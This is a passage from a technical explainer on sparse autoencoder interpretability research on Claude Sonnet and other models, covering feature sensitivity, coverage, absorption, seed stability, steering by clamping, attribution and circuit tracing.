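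Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents had average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94, while those with a million had 0.85 to 0.87. The trend held for all seven SAE designs in a separate set of smaller dictionaries. ReLU SAEs, the type Anthropic used for Sonnet, had the lowest sensitivity on one model and were among the lowest on the other. Dictionaries with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity, which might help Sonnet's dictionaries. These averages cover only fairly common features that still fire when the surrounding text is cut to about 20 tokens. That requirement excluded 79% of the sampled features from the million-latent SAEs, so the sensitivity of the rarer ones is unknown.

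### Are features better than neurons?

Four hand-picked features can show that interpretable features exist, but not that they are typical. Templeton and colleagues therefore used automated interpretability to compare 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. For each one, a language model reads text that activates it and explains what the feature or neuron responds to. The model then uses that explanation to predict activations on text it hasn't seen. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score.

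When Claude 3 Opus wrote the explanations and made the predictions, the features were significantly more interpretable on average than the neurons. Randomly chosen features also scored higher than neurons in the preceding layer on the 0-to-3 specificity scale. The researchers inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

Scaling Monosemanticity also tests whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons. A direction in the residual stream could in principle just reflect the activity of one neuron in an earlier layer, in which case researchers could read the neurons without an SAE. For a random sample of features from the 1M dictionary, the team measured the correlation with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The best-matching neurons also bore almost no resemblance in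 meaning to the features.

Huben thought 0.3 was remarkably high. He simulated a feature and about 240,000 neurons, all random and unrelated, and the largest correlation was below 0.02. This is expected, because two unrelated units typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or 0.003, over 100,000 tokens, and the largest of 240,000 such values should be about 0.015. His assumptions about Sonnet's size imply about 2.3 million neurons rather than 240,000, but the larger number raises the expected maximum only to about 0.016.

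Huben's simulation shows that the correlations are not due to chance, but it doesn't show that the features are copies of neurons. Real features and neurons respond to the same text, so a feature for French poetry would be correlated with a neuron that fires on French, English dialogue and web addresses, even though the two are different. A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature ($0.3^2 = 0.09$). The remaining 18% of features had a correlation above 0.3 with their closest neuron, and some of those may well match neurons that are already interpretable.

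### Predicting which text activates a feature

Automated interpretability usually compares text that activates a feature with random text, which can be an easy test. In August 2024 Anthropic described two harder ones. In one, the contrastive evaluation, Claude writes pairs of sentences to be as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The researchers find features that activate on only one sentence in a pair. They then show Claude other examples of text that activates the feature and ask it to predict which of the two sentences did.

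The team designed this test because features often behaved unexpectedly on such pairs. A "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another, which means that either the feature or its label is imprecise. The sensitivity tests had shown the same failure.

In the sort evaluation, Claude gets the strongest examples for two features and must decide which feature a new piece of text activates. Researchers can make this difficult by choosing features with similar meanings. A dictionary often contains clusters of related features that activate in different contexts, and the test measures whether Claude can tell them apart.

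Anthropic used the evaluations to compare its standard SAE with newer designs from other groups, using dictionaries of about 260,000 latents on a medium-sized model. The newer designs did better than the standard one, but the results didn't show which of them was best. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used standard SAEs, so its features are probably less interpretable than those the same team could have produced a few months later. The tanh penalty no longer made features harder to interpret, and the researchers guessed that other changes to their training recipe had fixed the problem.

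The team's choice of these measures was partly circular. It already believed strongly that a lower loss means better features, so it kept the measures that improved as the loss fell. Measures chosen this way are unlikely to reveal that a low loss is sometimes misleading.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A more basic check on automated interpretability is to apply it to models that have learned nothing from text, where there should be nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE and used it to judge whether marked tokens in a passage had activated the latent.

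In many settings, trained and randomly initialized models had similar scores, especially when the models were larger. Scores were close to chance, as they should have been, in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

Other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought it was more informative about the scoring than about SAEs. A transformer with random weights still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on one token. "Fires on this token" is the easiest explanation to write and check. In a 2023 study, Anthropic trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights and found many such single-token features. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such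 as computer code, and the team could not make sense of them. The automated scores did distinguish the trained version of that small model from the random one.

Heap and colleagues present evidence for the same explanation. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in the later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. Only trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and were still easy to explain.

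In one published example, a latent from a random model fired on "Stark" in the name of a Mississippi town, a lighting company and the superhero Tony Stark. Another fired on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". Both respond to a word's spelling regardless of its meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, however, fires on the bridge's name in Greek and Korean and on a photograph of the bridge, so a single-token explanation cannot account for it. Only a handful of Sonnet's features have been tested in this way. The main evidence for the 100 randomly chosen features is that they scored higher than neurons on automated measures, and such scores may partly reflect simple features that respond to individual words.

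Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't prove that SAEs learn something meaningful from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to do so. They recommend running a random network as a routine control.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE scored 0.88 on an automated interpretability test where random guessing would score 0.5, almost the same as the 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

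This is only limited evidence against SAEs, because the decoder could still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training also left the encoder unconstrained, and the encoder determines when a latent fires, which is what automated interpretability measures.

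The stricter control for labels froze the encoder at random values, so training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent fires. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so learning the encoder directions does matter for interpretability. It is still uncomfortable that so many latents with random encoder directions had reasonably good explanations. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a recognizable concept by luck.

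Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could compare the SAEs' directions with the true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mostly the common features. The test is harsh because the number of active features is 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with 3% for Sonnet if its width is 10,000. Still, Sonnet's dictionaries explain a similar share of the variance, and nobody has a list of Sonnet's true features to compare them with. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

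## Which concepts the dictionaries contain and which they miss

A dictionary with accurate labels can still lack many of the concepts that Sonnet uses. Nobody can read through millions of features to find what is missing, so Templeton and colleagues looked at small groups of related features and checked whether particular concepts, such as the chemical elements, had their own features.

### Neighborhoods and feature splitting

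To measure how close two latents are, the team took the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

Features that are close together usually have related meanings, even though nothing in this formula refers to text. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist destinations on other continents, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Around an immunology feature, the team found clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines. Legal and social immunity had a separate cluster, some distance from the medical ones.

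All three dictionaries reconstruct the same activation vectors, so the team could also compare latents from different dictionaries. Among these neighboring features, the smallest dictionary has one for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting lowers the training loss because a direction specific to Alcatraz, for example, fits a passage about the island better than a general San Francisco direction does, without requiring more active latents.

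Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features in the same neighborhood, but the smallest has nothing comparable there, and even its nearest features seem unrelated to earthquakes. This is evidence that larger dictionaries do more than split existing features, and that a small dictionary is an incomplete map of what Sonnet represents as well as a coarse one.

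### Testing for particular concepts

To find out whether a given concept had its own feature, Templeton and colleagues used a three-step test:

1. They gave Sonnet a phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. A person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

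An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would barely pass, while one that mentioned Feynman only as an example of such a physicist would fail.

Larger dictionaries had features for more of the concepts tested, but even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Sonnet can list all the boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. The true coverage might be slightly higher than 60%, because a borough's feature would count as missing if it ranked just outside the top five for the borough's name.

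In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, roughly estimated how many features the dictionaries miss. The largest dictionary has features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, Claude may have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary captures. Olah compared these rare features to dark matter because they may make up most of what a network contains yet be practically impossible to observe.

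In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben examined whether a dictionary reliably finds the features that matter. He took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the smallest dictionary and looked for related ones in the list for the largest. He found them for only seven, and found no match for phishing, betrayal or the steps in building a nuclear weapon. This is weak evidence that the largest dictionary lacks these features, because Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive.

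### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's frequency in the training text largely determines whether it gets a feature. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts are imperfect because, for example, a search for "lead" matches the verb as well as the element.

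Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually did not. In all four categories, the frequency at which a concept was more than 50% likely to have its own feature was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, and a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature there if it appears slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. The smallest dictionary has about a million live latents, and its threshold is slightly less than once in a million tokens. When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, some 85 times as many as the largest one.

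The authors speculate that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with $N$ live latents learned the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. But real dictionaries can use several latents for one concept, such as the eleven for San Francisco.

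It is also unclear whether a rare element lacks a feature because the SAE saw it too seldom or because Sonnet never learned to represent it distinctly, since the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own. If the SAE's data is the limiting factor, researchers could look for features on a chosen topic by training the SAE on more text about it. A commenter on Huben's post recommended this after training an SAE on chess data and finding that all its features were about chess. But the underlying model had also been finetuned on chess, so this example doesn't separate the two explanations either.

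### What a missing feature means

A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction, because several broader features can specify it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. The 40% of London boroughs without their own features may be represented the same way. But a person looking for one of those boroughs would then have to know which combination of features to look for, whereas much of the appeal of a dictionary is that each feature can be read separately.

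Giving every concept its own feature would take an enormous amount of compute. If the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute ($85^2 \approx 7{,}000$) for a single layer. This fits the estimate in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a full set of features for every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. The paper also expresses uncertainty about whether "all the features" is the right way to think about the problem.

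### Features with holes in them

Even when a concept has a feature, the feature may systematically fail to fire on some examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced one cause to the sparsity penalty. They studied hierarchies in which a specific "child" concept, such as the word "short", never appears without a more general "parent", such as starting with S.

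Suppose the model represents "short" and "starts with S" as perpendicular unit vectors, both with strength 1. If an SAE uses a separate latent for each, the total L1 penalty is $2\lambda$, or 10 with Anthropic's $\lambda$ of 5. A single latent along the sum of the two vectors reconstructs them just as well, but the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about 7.1. Training therefore favors a "short" latent that includes the S direction, along with a "starts with S" latent that stays off for the word "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

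They first showed the effect in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

They then found a real case in Gemma Scope. One latent is a fairly good detector of words that start with S but does not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead. Its direction aligns only weakly with the first-letter direction (cosine similarity 0.12), but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information. Zeroing the "short" latent hurt Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the first-letter component from its direction,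 zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

Ordinary feature splitting can be harmless by comparison. Another Gemma Scope dictionary has one latent for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with an uppercase L, and the two are easy to combine. With absorption, the exceptions are arbitrary, and someone looking at the feature's strongest examples has no reason to suspect them.

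Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some trained with an L1 penalty like Sonnet's. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Sonnet's dictionaries are very wide but also have many active latents, so it is hard to guess how much absorption they have. The measurements also cover only first letters, which are easy to check. Still, absorption could explain some of the misses in Anthropic's sensitivity test. For example, the brain sciences feature did not activate on a passage about axon growth, possibly because a more specific latent carried the general concept.

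More training data is unlikely to fix absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that absorption did not systematically fall with more data. We should expect this if absorption lowers the loss.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when a related kind of merger pays off, in which one latent for a whole family, such as fruit, replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. If $k$ children are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$, the merger saves $\lambda(k-1)$. It adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each child from the family. Merging is therefore cheaper when

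$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

On artificial data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 cases they tested. Other researchers have tried to build the hierarchy into the SAE. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained latents in linked parent-child pairs. They report that their design learns such pairs much better than existing SAEs and gets competitive results on several standard benchmarks.

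### Is there one right set of features?

San Francisco has one feature in one dictionary and eleven in another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that no dictionary size gives the correct number. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones.

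One test of completeness used two GPT-2 dictionaries, adding latents from the larger to the smaller one at a time. The reconstruction improved if a latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse if it duplicated something already there. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Many features in larger dictionaries, like the earthquake features, therefore capture information that smaller dictionaries miss.

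Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem. They combine separate concepts, because sparsity rewards doing so. For example, if a model represents three colors and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each color and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. This is sparser, but it no longer shows that color and shape are separate.

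Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Sonnet's middle dictionary also has an Einstein feature, which might split in a similar way.

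These results don't establish that "Einstein" is only the sum of these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and related concepts may just lie close together in the model's space. The study also covered only two language models, and its dictionaries were much smaller than Sonnet's. Its advice is to try several dictionary sizes and choose whichever suits the task.

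Templeton and colleagues had similarly cautioned that some of their own results might have changed if the SAE had grouped fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty into features differently, though they had seen no evidence of this.

### Different seeds, different features

A canonical dictionary should also be reproducible. Training starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its directions.

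Dictionaries can differ a lot even when only the training seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with different seeds and matched their latents to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one dictionary. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

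Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the model's features. Overlap between dictionaries fell as they grew, which is worrying for Sonnet's dictionary of 34 million latents. But SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the kind used for Sonnet, were more stable than TopK ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed the difference between designs on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%:

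| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. These dictionaries have only 16,384 latents, so the 81% figure may not hold for Sonnet's larger ones.

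Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Using 96 TopK dictionaries, they showed that removing unstable features barely affected reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features fire less often. Explanations of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, capitalization or punctuation. The unstable features in different dictionaries also spanned much the same region of the activation space, so training runs often seem to learn different directions within the same region. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

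Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic that researchers can make dictionaries consistent. With TopK SAEs on a language model, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features from different runs. Paulo and Belrose's 30% is instead the share of features that pass a strict threshold, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. On artificial data, Song and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered the true features much better than a standard SAE did (0.97 against 0.63), and its runs also agreed more with each other. The two designs rank in the opposite order on real language models, perhaps because the artificial data had exactly as many features as the SAE had latents.

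Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features either. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on small amounts of data reconstructed activations nearly as well as a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. But only 2% of features closely matched the reference's after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Anthropic published only one Sonnet dictionary of each size, so outsiders have no stability figure for any of them.

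It may be possible to estimate a feature's stability from a single run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that in TopK SAEs on small models, a feature with many close neighbors in its own dictionary was more likely to reappear in others. Crowding predicted this much better than how often the feature fired. The researchers had expected isolated features to be the most reproducible, since every run should have to find them. If crowding also predicts stability for Sonnet, the eleven San Francisco features are more likely to reappear in a new dictionary than a feature with no close neighbors.

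## Testing what a feature does inside the model

Text that activates a feature is evidence of what the feature responds to, but a feature could in principle respond reliably to a concept and have no effect on what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues therefore changed the activations of individual features while Sonnet was running and looked at how its output changed.

### Clamping one latent

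Their main method was clamping, which fixes one latent at a chosen value:

1. Sonnet processes the text up to its middle layer, which gives a residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ for each token.
2. The SAE splits $\mathbf{x}$ into its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the reconstruction error $\mathbf{r}$, so that $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{r}$.
3. The researchers replace one latent's activation in the reconstruction with the chosen value and leave all the others alone.
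4. They add the unchanged error back and run the remaining layers on the result.

They do this at every token. The procedure reduces to a short formula. Let $f$ be the feature's normal activation, $c$ the chosen value and $\mathbf{u}$ the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The reconstruction contains the term $f\mathbf{u}$, which clamping replaces with $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Nothing else changes, so

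$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - f\mathbf{u} + c\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{u}$$

The edit therefore doesn't depend on how well the dictionary reconstructs the rest of the vector. If the feature was inactive, $f$ is zero and clamping adds a fixed vector. Earlier steering methods also added vectors to a model's activations, but researchers typically built those vectors from examples of a behavior they had picked in advance.

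The team expressed $c$ as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data and usually tried values between −10 and 10. The encoder never outputs a negative activation, but the formula still works with a negative $c$, which pushes the vector in the opposite direction.

Interesting results typically required clamping a feature to a value outside its observed range. The researchers suspect this is because they changed only one feature, which had to make up for several related ones that would normally be active with it. For example, the five most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" include one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

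When a feature was clamped to about 100 times its maximum, in either direction, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. A likely reason is that transformers rescale the residual stream vector to a standard size before each component uses it, so a very large addition shrinks everything else. As an invented example, suppose the vector has length 100, the feature's maximum is 20, and the feature's direction is perpendicular to the rest of the vector. Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum adds a vector of length 200, and rescaling leaves the original content at about 45% of its former size. At 100 times, the original content falls to about 5%, so the later layers receive almost nothing except the clamped feature.

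Steering is a fairly independent check on a feature's label, because the researchers choose the label by reading text that activates the feature and then clamp the feature on prompts where it is normally inactive. When they clamped the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature had a more dramatic effect, which later became the basis of Golden Gate Claude.

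### The code error feature

The most detailed test of this kind used the code error feature from the smallest dictionary. This feature fires on bugs in several programming languages but not on typos in English. It responds to misspelled variable names such as "rihgt", array overflows, false assertions such as 1 == 2, attempts to add a string to a number, and programs that exit with an error code.

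To test its effect, the team gave Sonnet the transcript of a Python session in which someone defines a function that adds two numbers and then calls it with 1 and 2. Sonnet had to continue the transcript:

| Function in the prompt | Code error feature | What Sonnet wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times its maximum | An error message |
| Contains "rihgt" | Not clamped | An error message about the undefined name |
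| Contains "rihgt" | −5 times its maximum | 3, as if the code were correct |
| Contains "rihgt", followed by an extra ">>>" | −5 times its maximum | The function again, with the spelling corrected |

The error message for the correct function, that Python cannot add an integer to an integer, was made up. In the last experiment, the extra ">>>" is the symbol Python displays when it is ready for a new line of code, and Sonnet used that line to fix the bug.

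The repair suggests that the feature is also connected to what Sonnet represents about the bug itself. A feature that meant only "an error message comes next" could explain why Sonnet invents a message when the feature is set to a high value and omits one when it is set to a low value, but it would not easily explain the repair. The repair is also the most fragile of the results, because it depended on the details of the prompt. The paper shows single outputs for these experiments and gives no success rates.

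### The addition feature

Another feature in the smallest dictionary responds to functions that perform addition. If a program defines a function called "bar" that adds its two inputs, the feature fires on "bar" when the program later uses it. If "bar" multiplies its inputs, the feature doesn't fire. It also fires when "bar" does no arithmetic but calls another function that adds. Sonnet then has to infer what "bar" does from the other function's definition for the feature to fire correctly, so the feature can't simply be detecting a name or a nearby plus sign.

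The team then asked Sonnet for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet normally gives the correct answer, 2. With the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

Sonnet took the right inputs from the program but applied the wrong operation to them, so its later layers apparently use this direction to determine which operation to perform. This is stronger evidence than a change of topic would be, because a feature that only made Sonnet more likely to talk about addition would not explain why the answer was 3. Even without clamping, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the output when Sonnet ran a block of code that involved an addition function.

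### Ablation and attribution

Clamping a feature to several times its maximum shows that the feature can change the output, but not that it contributes to what Sonnet normally writes. To test this more directly, the researchers use ablation, setting the feature to zero at one token and measuring how the output changes. In the clamping formula, this means setting $c = 0$, so the vector becomes $\mathbf{x} - f\mathbf{u}$.

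They measured the output with logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a prompt whose correct continuation is "Sacramento", they might take the difference between the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany":

$$L = \text{logit}(\text{Sacramento}) - \text{logit}(\text{Albany})$$

Taking the difference between the logits of two state capitals isolates what favors one over the other. A feature that makes any city name more likely raises both logits, so its effect on the difference mostly cancels out.

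Ablation is slow because each active latent at each token needs its own run of the model. With 300 active latents per token, a prompt of 15 tokens would take 4,500 runs. Attribution estimates all of these effects at once using the gradient of $L$, which gives the rate at which $L$ changes as the vector moves in any direction. If the later layers responded linearly, removing $f\mathbf{u}$ would change $L$ by exactly the length removed times the slope in that direction:

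$$L(\mathbf{x}) - L(\mathbf{x} - f\mathbf{u}) \approx f\,(\mathbf{u} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L)$$

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution. One backward pass through the later layers gives the gradient at every token, and computing each feature's attribution then requires only a dot product.

The later layers are not linear, so the estimate can be wrong. For example, an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token may hardly respond to a small change but respond strongly to a large one. The team checked the estimate by ablating every active feature on two prompts. Attribution correlated with the effect of ablation at about 0.81, while the feature's activation correlated with it at only 0.12.

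The correlation of 0.12 between features' activations and their effects means that activation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the effects, at least on these two prompts. The most active features on a prompt may therefore not be the ones that explain the answer.

### How Sonnet got to "Sacramento" and "sad"

One of these prompts was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it, Sonnet needs to connect Bryant with a team or city, the city with California, and California with its capital. The five features whose ablation most affected "Sacramento", compared with "Albany", were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

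Someone looking only at the most active features would probably have missed several of these. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active across the prompt, the California feature was 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which responds to the city's area codes among other things, was 162nd. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were also among the ten with the highest attributions, but three were among the ten most active.

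Features connected with Bryant might matter for any question about him, so the researchers also asked Sonnet to name his team's biggest rival. The two features with the largest effects on the answer "Boston" were those for Bryant and the Lakers, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if Sonnet uses them only when the question requires them.

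The other prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and the researchers compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. The two most important features, by both ablation and attribution, were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The sadness feature was active on "John feels", so Sonnet had already partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer. The feature for wanting to be alone also had a separate effect on the answer, which suggests that later layers were still processing what John had said. Ranking by activation again gave a less useful list. Excluding features that fire on the start of any text, its second and third entries were for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone".

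Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With other tokens in place of "Albany", the method sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. They suspect that these features help Sonnet continue with a city name instead of a pointless statement such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball". On some other prompts, the important features described only the input or the output. They suspect that most of the relevant computation on those prompts happened in layers before or after the middle one, for which they had no dictionary.

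### Why a list of features is not a circuit

The five Bryant features all come from the same layer, so none of them can have activated another there. Ablation shows that each one affects the answer through the later layers, but not what activated it or what it activates next. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the features form a chain from Bryant to the Lakers to Los Angeles to California to Sacramento. Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" for an account that includes these connections as well as the features.

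Connections between features are hard to trace with SAEs because SAEs describe the model's activations rather than the computations that produce them. SAEs placed before and after an MLP would find features on each side, but thousands of neurons lie in between, and many of them contribute to several unrelated computations. Templeton and colleagues wanted to use transcoders instead, which predict an MLP's output from its input, replacing the neurons with interpretable units.

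In cross-layer superposition, several layers each compute part of a feature, so a circuit built from single-layer transcoders would split one step into several fragments. Working on the residual stream, as the Sonnet project did, doesn't solve this, because a circuit has to separate the layers' contributions again.

Attention is another gap in the analysis. Much of the computation in the Bryant example must involve moving information from his name to the end of the prompt, where Sonnet gives its answer. A complete circuit would explain why attention heads moved that information rather than something else. The team expected many attentional features to be spread across several heads, just as concepts are spread across neurons.

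Interference also affects the connections between features. Feature directions are not quite perpendicular, so almost every feature has a nonzero connection to almost every later one, even when the two are unrelated. Reading the connections from the model's weights would therefore produce a huge number of meaningless links. This was one reason the team relied on attribution, which measures effects on a particular prompt.

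### Anthropic's circuit tracing

Anthropic took up these problems in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the SAE with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. The transcoder's prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to that point:

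$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and the columns of $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ are the vectors these features add at layer $\ell$. If a model repeats or strengthens the same concept over many layers, one feature can represent the whole process. On one example prompt, this shortened the average path from input to output to 2.3 steps, from 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

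The researchers trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million features across all layers. They built a replacement model that uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs. For the small model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

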